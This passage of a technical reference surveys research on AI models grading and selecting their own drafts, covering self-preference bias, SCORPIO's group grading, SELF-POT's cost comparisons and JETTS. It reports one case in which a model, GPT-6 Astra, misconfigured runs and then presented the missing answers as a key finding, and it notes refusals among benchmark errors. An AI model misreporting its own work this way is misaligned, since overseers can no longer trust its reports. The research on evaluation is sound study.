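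GPT-4 could also distinguish its own summaries from other texts 73.5% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, and as the models improved, their preference for their own summaries grew too. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labelled as their own when the prompt gave the wrong authors. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, though the researchers say they haven't proved it.

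The order of the summaries had a large effect too. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries changed places, and GPT-4 reversed 25%. A system that compares drafts in pairs should therefore show the model each pair in both orders.

Checklists reduce self-preference but don't remove it. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when graders compared two answers directly than when they used a checklist. They think direct comparison makes it easier for a model to identify its own answer. Grading one item at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading the whole list at once, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce it.

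A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make any grader more lenient towards them. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation on the programming problems, where GPT-5 had been about 20 times as lenient towards its own code. When they compared answers within four groups of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups, but fell to zero in the easiest.

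Self-preference also depends on the kind of constraint. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a majority of five other graders did, after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. Its self-preference was among the strongest on items about communication and emergency referrals, and comparatively weak on items about following instructions. For the studio's notice, self-preference would probably distort the grade for friendly tone more than the grade for the word limit.

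A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A panel of graders helps somewhat. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among graders from five model families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The graders' accuracy mattered more than the variety of families.

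Self-preference matters most when the candidates come from different writers. If the studio's owner writes a fourth notice to compare with the model's three drafts, the model may choose one of its own even though the owner's is better.

A model can also overlook a fault in its own work when it has no one else's work to compare it with. The research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A checklist item for whether every run had returned an answer could have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to include it.

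## SCORPIO: what repeated self-grading can and cannot fix

One remedy for a grader that misses violations is to have it grade each draft several times. On IF-RewardBench, repeated votes helped one model noticeably and another hardly at all. Buvanesh and colleagues offer an explanation by separating a grader's random errors from its consistent ones. They also introduce SCORPIO ("scoring candidates over random partitions"), a way for a model to grade a large pool of its own answers with little compute. They test on mathematics, code and puzzles, where an answer is either right or wrong, so the results don't apply directly to a notice with four constraints.

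### Scoring candidates alone, in pairs or in groups

The simplest approach is to grade each candidate in its own call. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and graded each answer up to 50 times. Each time, it rewrote the answer as a formal proof, looked for errors, and decided whether the final answer was correct. An answer's score was the share of gradings that judged it correct. If the top scores were close and the final answers differed, the model compared those answers in pairs, 100 times per pair.

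| Test | Single answer | Most common of 200 answers | Answer chosen by grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was right, and 124 shared the same wrong answer. Voting chose that wrong answer, but the grader scored it 36% and the right answer 98%.

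Grading 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 calls, which Zhao and colleagues estimated would cost about $650 per question. Discarding weak answers after ten gradings reduced this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the grader reduced it to $12.

Scores also tend to cluster near the top of the scale when each answer is graded on its own. On MATH, the three best answers to a question had an average score of nearly 90%. Grading without the pairwise comparisons led to correct answers on 457 questions, slightly fewer than voting.

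*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on pairwise comparison, in which the model reads two of its own answers in one call and rates each from 1 to 10. V1 first compares every answer with a minimum number of others. It then pairs answers with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons should help most with the ranking. Wins by a larger margin count for more, so a 9-to-2 win has more weight than a 6-to-5 win.

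OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.3% of a set of programming problems when it used V1 to choose among 16 candidates per problem, compared with 66.1% when it scored each program alone. On one problem, another small model scoring programs alone gave 12 of 16 the maximum score of 10, although only four were correct. V1 also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash fix real software faults. The model fixed 26.3% of them with its first attempt, 28.3% when it picked from eight attempts by scoring each alone, and 33.3% when it compared them in pairs.

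SCORPIO extends this to groups, and replaces the tournament with chance:

1. Shuffle the N candidates and divide them into groups of K.
2. Show the model one group per call. It compares the candidates, explains its reasoning, and rates each from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat for M rounds, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Average each candidate's M ratings and return the candidate with the highest average.

This takes MN/K grading calls. With 128 candidates in groups of four, each round takes 32 calls, so ten rounds take 320.

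| Method | Calls to grade all 128 candidates once | Gradings per candidate from 128 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 128 | 1 |
| Random pairs | 64 | 2 |
| Random groups of four | 32 | 4 |

Comparing every possible pair would take 8,128 calls. A call with four candidates costs more than a call with one because the model reads and writes more text, so Buvanesh and colleagues compared methods by total dollar cost.

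### Systematic error and noise

Buvanesh and colleagues measure how well a model ranks its own answers by taking every pair of one good and one bad answer. The ranking error is the share of these pairs in which the bad answer scores at least as high as the good one, so a tie counts as an error.

For a single pair, let p be the chance of such an error. Let Z be 1 when the error happens and 0 when it doesn't, so that the average of Z is p. Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z and its average is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

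p = p² + p(1 − p)

The paper calls p² the squared bias (systematic error) and p(1 − p) the variance (noise). Noise is greatest when p is 0.5 and disappears when the grader always ranks the pair the same way, whether right or wrong.

Suppose the grader compares a pair five times, each comparison is independent, and the majority decides:

| Error rate of one grading | Systematic error | Noise | Error rate after five votes |
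|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | More than 0.99 |

Repeated grading makes a grader more consistent but doesn't correct the errors it makes consistently. The first two graders are equally noisy, but voting nearly halves the error rate of one and raises the other's. The third is almost always wrong, even though it is the most consistent of the three.

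A real pool contains pairs of both kinds. If p is 0.3 for 80% of the pairs and 0.7 for the rest, the ranking error is 38% with one vote and 30% with five. More votes can't reduce it below 20%, because the grader usually gets the other 20% of pairs wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found both effects on a difficult test built from Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes. Each item has one right and one wrong answer, and the grader must pick the right one. Five votes raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview from 84.5% to 92%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 43.2% to 35.4%. If o1-preview had been equally likely to err on every item, five votes would have raised its accuracy to about 97%. The shortfall suggests that o1-preview consistently got some items wrong.

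The gains from averaging also level off when the grader is reasonably good. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. Averaging 16 gradings raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gains shrank with more gradings because errors on harder examples tended to repeat.

Those scores averaged all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of using only the rating it wrote. If a model gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 8.4. This removed all ties, which had affected 26.7% of single comparisons with ordinary ratings. One grading of this kind was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones, so where a service provides the probabilities, using them reduces noise with far fewer gradings.

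### Consistency is not accuracy

A user can measure a grader's noise without knowing the correct answers by repeating a grading and counting how often the verdict changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), verdicts on pairs of answers flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of questions. Since the noise varies so much between questions, a system could save money by grading each pair twice and grading it again only if the verdicts disagree.

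Stable verdicts can still be biased, so stability is limited evidence of quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges, including on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves when they repeated a judgement, but both strongly favoured answers in one position. When each pair of answers is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. The high consistency is partly explained by the researchers' use of settings that minimise random variation.

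A grader's preference for whichever draft comes first is easy to fix. Repeated grading doesn't remove the preference if the same draft always comes first, but shuffling the drafts before each grading turns it into noise, which averaging reduces. SCORPIO's random groups do this automatically. Shuffling doesn't fix errors that are unrelated to position, such as overlooking a missing refund date in the notice or preferring a certain style of writing.

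### What SCORPIO improved

Buvanesh and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on problems from a university-run mathematics contest, 131 programming problems, and 100 puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and graded its own answers. SCORPIO graded them in groups of four and was compared with V1 and with scoring each answer alone. No method could use more compute for grading than scoring every answer alone three times would take.

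On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the strongest rival's. It also matched or beat the rival's best result with 17% to 42% less total compute, including the compute used to write the answers. On code, all three methods reached similar accuracy, but SCORPIO used 18% less compute with GPT-OSS-20B.

On average, SCORPIO's final accuracy was still 14.3 points below coverage (pass@128). For about one problem in seven, the model had written a right answer but chosen a wrong one.

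More grading would not have closed that gap. From round 10 to round 20, noise fell by 19% to 28%, while systematic error changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers extended the trend in the noise and estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with many more rounds.

That last figure is an extrapolation, and p² only approximates the error that repetition can't remove. A pair with p = 0.3 contributes 0.09 to systematic error, although enough votes would rank it correctly nearly every time. This is why the measured systematic error falls at first. It nearly levels off after 10 to 20 rounds, so most of what remains probably comes from pairs in which the bad answer has the higher average rating.

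Results differ on whether a larger pool makes selection harder. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran V1 on the programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B, going from 8 to 128 candidates improved the final answers only modestly, and the gap to coverage grew from about 5 points to 11. Zhao and colleagues found that conversion improved as the pool grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer that is clearly argued, and so easier to verify. But they left out questions where voting already gave the right answer, and they graded each answer far more times.

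### Why comparison can correct a consistent mistake

One contest problem shows how a group can fix an error that repetition can't. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations for the positive numbers x, y and z. There are two solutions, with products of 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers, 45 were right and 67 gave 576. One of those wrong answers started from the assumption that all three numbers were greater than 1, which rules out the smaller product.

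When the model graded that answer alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts, for an average of 9.95. The average fell to 2.60 when the model graded the answer in random groups of four. In one of these groups, three answers gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, took into account that positive numbers can be smaller than 1, and checked that the smaller solution worked. It rated the right answer 10 and the three wrong ones 1, although they were the majority.

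Grading this answer alone a hundred times would have confirmed the mistake. The other answers gave the model something to check, which is also why scoring answers one at a time had a higher systematic error than scoring them in groups.

Larger groups give each candidate more gradings for the same money, which reduces noise. But on code, groups of eight had a higher systematic error than smaller groups with both models, presumably because comparing eight programs at once is harder than comparing four. The researchers therefore settled on groups of four.

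The value of V1's tournament is less clear. Using 16 candidates, Singh and colleagues found that it solved 76.3% of the 131 programming problems, against 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems. With 128 candidates, Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs had a similar or lower ranking error with the same amount of compute. Pairing similar candidates reduced systematic error on code but produced noisier rankings, probably because those comparisons are harder. The studies also combine the ratings differently, so pool size may not be the reason they disagree. Random pairing is at least much easier to set up.

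### A different grader

If a model's own blind spots limit its grading, another model might do better. In a smaller experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's answers but changed the grader, using 20 rounds of SCORPIO with each grader.

| Grader | Ranking error: mathematics | Ranking error: code | Final accuracy: mathematics | Final accuracy: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 17% | 23% | 67.6% | 57.0% |
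| GPT-OSS-20B | 7% | 13% | 75.0% | 71.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, so this doesn't show that being an outsider alone makes a grader better. A larger Qwen model also improved on self-grading. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, tests this better because its systematic error on code was almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. The two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, with Gemma alone right on 7.7% and Qwen alone right on 6.2%. Since they make some different mistakes, combining their ratings might cancel part of the error, but the researchers didn't test this.

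### The gap in frontier models

The main experiments used small models. Buvanesh and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and choose among them with SCORPIO. Accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, and again noise kept falling while systematic error did not. The model compared summaries of its attempts, so some of its mistakes may have come from faults the summaries left out.

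Better selection could still raise newer models' scores substantially. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds than it does on average with a single attempt. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the difference is 20.9 points. The test has 66 tasks, so these gains equal about 9 and 14 tasks. The best single-attempt score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 67.2%, from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

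These gains are what a perfect selector would achieve, and some of them may be easy to get. The Terminal-Bench developers report that, apart from ordinary wrong solutions, most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and attempts that exceed the output limit. A selector could reject those without judging the work. The developers also removed two tasks that all the latest models solved every time, which slightly widens the average gap between one attempt and five.

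### Prompts with many constraints

The distinction between systematic error and noise should apply fully to checklists, because the arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no event. Here, p could be the chance that a grader passes a violated constraint. If the grader passes the studio's 65-word notice 30% of the time, the majority of five votes will usually be right, but if it passes the notice 70% of the time, the majority will usually be wrong.

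The ranking error needs a small change because notices aren't simply right or wrong. It could include only pairs in which one notice beats the other under IF-RewardBench's rule.

The benefit of comparing answers probably carries over only in part from mathematics to following instructions. If two answers to a mathematics problem disagree, the grader knows that at least one is wrong, but two notices can differ in every sentence and both comply. Comparison should still help with omissions, because a notice without a refund date looks incomplete beside one that has it. It should help less with a word limit, since a grader comparing a 65-word notice with a 37-word one can see that it is longer but not that it exceeds the limit of 60.

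Comparison also works only if at least one draft gets the constraint right. If 70% of a large pool of posts contain forbidden hashtags, a post with hashtags will share a group of four with at least one clean post 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Because the groups change each round, it will very likely be compared with a clean post eventually. If every post has hashtags, comparing them doesn't help the grader notice the violation, so it needs a checklist.

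Kwok and colleagues provide some evidence for comparing answers on separate criteria. Their grader compared two attempts at a task on three questions: whether each attempt met all the requirements, produced output in the right format, and had logs free of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. Part of that gain may come from averaging three gradings instead of using one.

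Splitting up the grading can also make it less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini check parts of a mathematical solution in separate conversations, it missed 23% of wrong solutions instead of 17%, and rejected 19% of right ones instead of 14%. Splitting may do less harm when the grader is checking instructions, because it can check for exclamation marks without knowing the refund date, whereas a step in a proof depends on earlier steps.

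The best number of drafts to grade per call may be smaller when the checklist is long. SCORPIO uses four ratings per call, but checking four drafts against ten constraints takes 40 verdicts. Wen and colleagues found that graders got worse as the number of constraints in a prompt grew, so in a call with many constraints and several drafts, both could reduce accuracy. A user could start with pairs and test whether accuracy falls with larger groups.

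Most users will have only a few drafts. The studio's three notices fit in one call, so five rounds with the order shuffled take five calls. The studio doesn't need a tournament, and most of SCORPIO's savings on large pools don't apply.

In one of the paper's examples, a model broke an instruction more often after repeatedly combining its own answers. In this method, called recursive self-aggregation, the model reads several of its answers, writes a new one that combines them, and repeats this over several rounds. The prompt for one programming problem required a complete Python program in a single reply, but 5.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's first 128 answers tried to use outside tools instead. After ten rounds, the share had grown to 40%.

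When SCORPIO graded the answers after each round and only the better half went forward, these violations almost disappeared, and accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%. This result comes from a single problem, and a reply that tries to call a tool is much easier to recognise than a notice that runs five words over its limit.

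## SELF-POT: choosing against revising when every call is charged

Comparisons between choosing and revising often leave out some of the computation, as the Self-Refine paper did when it compared one refined answer with four samples. Yang and colleagues designed SELF-POT to make the comparison fairer. One model does all the drafting, grading and rewriting for a task, and the researchers count the tokens and dollars each call uses. The study is from October 2026, so its models are much closer to current ones than those in most earlier experiments.

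None of SELF-POT's tasks tests instruction following. JETTS, a benchmark from 2025, makes a similar comparison on prompts with written constraints, though it uses older models and doesn't count the calls used for grading.

### The tasks and the budget

SELF-POT has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line jobs. Yang and colleagues fixed the set before testing any method on it. They ran five low-cost models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5.

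A single answer to a mathematics or programming problem can use up to 131,072 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The other methods get a multiple of that allowance.

| Method | Allowance | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 2× | A fixed rule picks one, with no further model call |
| Three candidates | 4× | The same model reads all three and names one |
| One revision | 4× | The model criticises its answer, then keeps or rewrites it |

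For programming, the fixed rule runs both programs on the example tests printed in the problem and keeps the one that passes more. For mathematics, the rule is majority voting. Ties go to the earlier candidate, so a vote between two different answers always returns the first. We can therefore learn almost nothing about voting from the mathematics result for two candidates.

Grading can use as many tokens as answering. During development, each call that chose between candidates used about 15,000 to 62,000 tokens. One critique used 58,173 tokens, nearly all of them for hidden reasoning, to produce 255 characters of text. A study that counts only the tokens used for drafts would omit these calls.

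The allowances are upper limits, and actual use varied. On mathematics and programming, generating three candidates and choosing one used 3.2 to 5.8 times as much compute as a single answer, while revision used 1.2 to 1.9 times as much.

### Gains in mathematics and losses in programming

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single answer from the same model.

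| Tasks | Two candidates, fixed rule | Three candidates, model chooses | One revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The revision column covers only Flash and Qwen3-Next, because the other models' context windows could not fit both an answer and a full critique. For the last two kinds of task, the candidates are plans instead of finished answers.

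Four of the five models did better on mathematics when they chose among their own answers. Flash gained the most, solving 52 of the 60 problems instead of 46, but with so few problems, no single model's gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In the two programming results, three candidates and a careful reading by the model unexpectedly did worse than two candidates and a simple test, mostly because the model often returned no choice at all.

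### When the grader returns no choice

The judging prompt tells the model to check the decisive steps of each candidate and end with the letter of its choice. SELF-POT's original rules treated a run without a valid letter as a failure, even if all three programs were correct. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but submitted only 55 correct answers. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, either the reply had no valid letter or the run never reached the judging step. In the other six, the model picked a wrong program.

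Yang and colleagues then applied different selection rules to the saved candidates. The totals below cover all five models, with 100 problems each.

| Rule | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 419 |
| Model's choice, with no fallback | 376 |
| Model's choice, or the first non-empty candidate if there is none | 437 |
| Candidate that passes the most example tests | 453 |

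The fallback turned a loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 without any extra calls, and is probably the cheapest improvement in the study. It matters just as much for the pottery studio. If the grader's reply is cut off, the studio's software should send the first notice rather than an empty email.

Some of the 18-answer gain over a single answer may come from having spare candidates rather than judging them well. A model's first attempt is sometimes empty or incomplete, and the fallback skips empty ones. The researchers devised these rules after seeing the original results and applied them to saved answers, so nobody has yet run them on new drafts.

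### Tests that are cheaper than a judge

The example tests did better than the model's choice even with the fallback. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, and the tests identified a correct one in 453 of those. Leaving out the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

The difference came entirely from the 98 pools that contained both correct and incorrect programs. Selecting with the tests gave a correct program in 94 of these, compared with 78 for the model's choice with the fallback. So the tests were better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, and also more reliable at returning an answer.

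The example tests check only part of what a program must do, so a program can pass them and still fail the hidden tests that SELF-POT uses to grade the final submission. But every program that passed the hidden tests also passed the examples, so the rule never rejected a program that would have passed the hidden tests. Likewise, a program that counts words won't reject a compliant notice for its length.

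Using the model only to break ties didn't help either. Two or more candidates shared the top test score in 465 pools, so this rule still called the model nearly every time, and it produced 452 correct submissions instead of 453. The choice between tied programs mattered in only 13 of those pools, because the tied programs were all correct in 426 and all wrong in 26.

Written instructions would leave more for a judge to decide. Two notices can pass a word count and a search for exclamation marks while only one gives a refund date. The programming result is a good reason to run simple checks like these first, but it doesn't show that a model's judgement is useless for the constraints they can't cover.

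Math problems have no example tests, so the alternative to having the model choose is a vote among its three answers. On the 292 complete pools, voting gave 182 correct answers and the model's choice with the fallback gave 186. The difference could easily be chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Qwen3-Next did slightly worse by choosing than by voting. It had a correct answer among its three for 38 problems but chose a wrong one for eight of them. A fallback couldn't have helped, because the model always returned a valid choice.

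### Revision changed very little

Flash and Qwen3-Next each revised their answers to all 160 mathematics and programming problems. Of the 320 first answers, 68 were wrong, and revision produced correct answers in only two of those cases. In one, the model fixed a real mistake, and in the other, it completed an answer it hadn't finished the first time. Revision also lost two of the 252 correct answers. The model rewrote one of them incorrectly. In the other case, Flash's critique used up its whole allowance, and the system submitted nothing instead of the correct program it already had.

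The models seem to have approved most of their own work. The low cost of revision supports this, since there is no rewrite to pay for when a critique approves an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly when it decided when to stop refining. If a model rarely finds its own errors, one round of revision is fairly safe but improves almost nothing.

Using less compute for the critique isn't an obvious solution. In the development tests, a low-effort critique confidently gave a different answer to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all three attempts. Critiques with an eighth or a sixteenth of the usual allowance stopped mid-reasoning and gave no verdict.

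### Actions that cannot be undone

Best-of-n works only if unwanted candidates can be thrown away. Suppose the studio asks a model to write the notice, email it to everyone in Saturday's class, and issue the refunds. The model can't send three emails and keep the best one, because the customers would already have received all three.

In SELF-POT's app workflows and command-line tasks, each action changes the environment, and the rules forbid the model from starting again or working in several copies at once. The researchers therefore had it write two or four plans and carry out only the one it chose. The rejected plans never run, so nobody can know whether one of them was better, and coverage has no meaning.

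Choosing between plans helped Flash slightly. It completed 82 of 160 workflows with two plans and 81 with four, up from 78. The average fell because other models often failed before starting the workflow. With two plans, MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS failed in 117. These models couldn't handle the required format, so we can't judge from these results whether comparing plans is a good idea.

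Revision did the most harm on these tasks. The model reviewed its progress after every two steps and added advice to its own instructions. Flash completed 78 workflows without these reviews and 55 with them, gaining 11 that it had failed and losing 34 that it had completed.

Test environments can sometimes avoid the restriction by giving each attempt its own copy of the computer, which is presumably how SCORPIO could choose among eight attempts at command-line tasks. This doesn't work for a real customer list, which has no such copy. For writing tasks, the simple solution is to finish drafting and choosing before sending anything.

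### More candidates or a better model

Yang and colleagues also compared the low-cost models with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive Anthropic model. Costs are per task and use DeepSeek's peak prices.

| Tasks | Setup | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Flash, single answer | 46 of 60 | $0.051 |
| | Flash, vote among three | 50 of 60 | $0.144 |
| | Flash, model chooses from three | 52 of 60 | $0.176 |
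| | Opus 5.5, single answer | 57 of 60 | $0.103 |
| Programming | Flash, single answer | 99 of 100 | $0.013 |
| | GPT-OSS, two candidates | 97 of 100 | $0.052 |
| | Opus 5.5, single answer | 93 of 100 | $0.028 |
| App workflows | Flash, two plans | 82 of 160 | $0.020 |
| | Opus 5.5, single attempt | 148 of 160 | $0.097 |
| Command line | Flash, single attempt | 3 of 30 | $0.307 |
| | Opus 5.5, single attempt | 13 of 30 | $1.930 |

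On mathematics, the extra drafts from Flash were not worth the money at peak prices. Opus solved five more problems than Flash's best setup and cost about 40% less. DeepSeek charges about half as much off-peak, which would lower the cost of generating three candidates and choosing one to $0.088 per problem. Opus would then cost 1.5 cents more per problem but still solve five more problems.

In programming, the cheapest option, a single answer from Flash, was also the most accurate, solving 99 problems. A large gain from using two candidates can therefore be misleading. GLM-5 had the biggest gain of any model on any kind of task, from 66 to 81, but it still scored below Flash and cost $0.212 per problem, about sixteen times as much.

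Opus's 93 understates its ability. Six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a common mathematics library that the grading computer didn't have. With numpy installed, Opus also scored 99.

It therefore makes sense to try a single answer from a better model before paying for more candidates from a weak one. Extra candidates are more worthwhile when no better model is affordable, or when the better model still sometimes fails and there is a cheap way to recognise its good answers. SELF-POT didn't test Opus with several candidates, so its results don't show how much selection would help a strong model.

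### JETTS: the same comparison on written instructions

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, which tests how much a judge model can improve another model's answers in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The ten judges have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and most were trained specifically to grade. For instruction following, four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families answer prompts from IFEval and AlpacaEval.

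JETTS compares two ways to use ten answers. In the first, the model writes one answer by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling. A judge compares every pair in both orders, and the system returns the answer with the most wins. In the second, the model starts from the greedy answer and revises it up to nine times, using the judge's score and critique each time. The model may reply that no revision is needed. The judge then picks from all the versions.

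The table averages the results for the four models, using SFR-Judge-70B, one of the strongest judges.

| Method | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer | 80.2% | 36.9% |
| Random choice from ten answers | 78.0% | 38.4% |
| Judge's choice from ten answers | 81.3% | 49.3% |
| Revision with the judge's critiques | 82.2% | 37.8% |
| Perfect choice from ten answers | 90.6% | 63.8% |

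The paper concludes that critiques are "currently ineffective" for guiding revision. That is fair for AlpacaEval, where choosing gained 12 points and revising gained one. But on IFEval, where the constraints are explicit, revising did slightly better. With this judge, revising beat the single answer for all four models and beat choosing for two of them. Five judges could both choose answers and guide revision, and revising had the higher average on IFEval with all five. With the two weakest judges, the models still scored below their single greedy answers.

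Much of this probably comes from the different starting points. On IFEval, randomly sampled answers complied less often than greedy ones. The 70B judge's choice was 3.4 points better than a random pick from the pool, but only 1.1 points better than the greedy answer. Revision started from the greedy answer and could leave it unchanged. Sampling with less randomness could reduce this disadvantage, though the drafts would then be more alike.

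Revision also needed far fewer grading calls. Comparing ten answers in pairs, in both orders, takes 90 calls to the judge. Nine revisions need at most nine critiques, and on IFEval the final round of comparisons added nothing on average for the 70B judge. JETTS doesn't count these calls, but SELF-POT does, so revision would look even better under its rules. Scoring each answer separately would cut the 90 calls to ten, but it worked worse because the judges were too lenient, and the most lenient ones often gave all ten answers the same high score.

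One result comes close to pure self-selection. Llama-3.1-8B, without any training as a judge, compared its own ten answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B's answers | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer | 72.8% | 27.3% |
| Random choice from ten | 67.8% | 26.8% |
| Its own choice from ten | 69.9% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from ten | 87.8% | 55.1% |

On general requests, the model's choices were clearly better than its greedy answer. On explicit constraints, it could tell good answers from bad ones slightly better than chance, but its choices were still worse than its greedy answer. A perfect grader would have added 15 points, so the pool held many compliant answers that the model failed to pick. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and it used a general prompt about quality instead of a checklist, so a current model should do much better.

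Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions to find out why the critiques helped so little. The judges tended to comment on style and overlook substance. In one case, a model had to count how many squares in a grid contained the centre square, and it answered 14 instead of 19. The judge praised the solution as concise and easy to follow, so the model left the error in. In another, the judge complained that a correct solution took more steps than necessary, and the model pointlessly rewrote it several times. Both examples come from mathematics, but a judge could also praise a notice's warm tone and miss that it has no refund date.

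### Stopping at the first good candidate

DeCRIM's sampling variant graded each candidate as it arrived and stopped at the first one that passed. A system that gives candidates a numerical score can similarly stop at the first one that meets a set threshold.

The example grader from the start of this reference passes 66% of drafts. With a limit of four drafts, a system that stops at the first pass writes about 1.5 on average. Its final accuracy is 81.0%, the same as when it writes all four and picks at random from those that pass, so writing and grading the other 2.5 drafts doesn't improve accuracy.

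Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, applied the idea to programming agents, which fix software faults over many steps. They trained a separate critic to read an agent's whole attempt and predict whether it succeeded. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, stopping early with this critic gained 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts, or about 1.4 attempts per task if the full pool was eight, as in the paper's main selection test. In that test, picking the best of eight by the critic's score beat a random pick by 15.9 points, counting only tasks where the choice could make a difference.

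To train the critic, an OpenAI model marked about 150,000 pieces of work by agents against a checklist of 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user, ignoring instructions or testing too little. The critic learned to predict both these marks and the final outcome. The marks mattered because only 4% of the work had a record of how much of the agent's code survived. Critics that learned only from benchmark tasks were no better than chance at predicting success in real use, so a grader may be unreliable on prompts unlike those it was tested on.

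If the threshold for early stopping is too low, the system accepts the first draft that wrongly passes, and if it is too high, the system keeps writing drafts until it reaches the limit and saves no calls. Early stopping also requires writing drafts one at a time, so a user may wait longer than if the system wrote several at once.

### Choosing first and then editing

A system can also combine choosing and revising. It picks the best of several drafts, then gives that draft and its critique to an editor. This works only if the critique is right about the reasons for the choice as well as the choice itself.

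Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models to write better critiques of this kind. Each model reads two answers, explains their strengths and weaknesses, and names the better one. Rewarding only the right choice is a weak lesson, because a model can guess correctly half the time and give bad reasons. The researchers therefore used 12,000 critiques written by people to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover. That model checks each point in a new critique and labels it correct, missing or wrong. A critique that makes the right choice then earns a bonus based on:

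score = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. With three right, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one, which suits editing because an editor who follows a false criticism may spoil a good draft.

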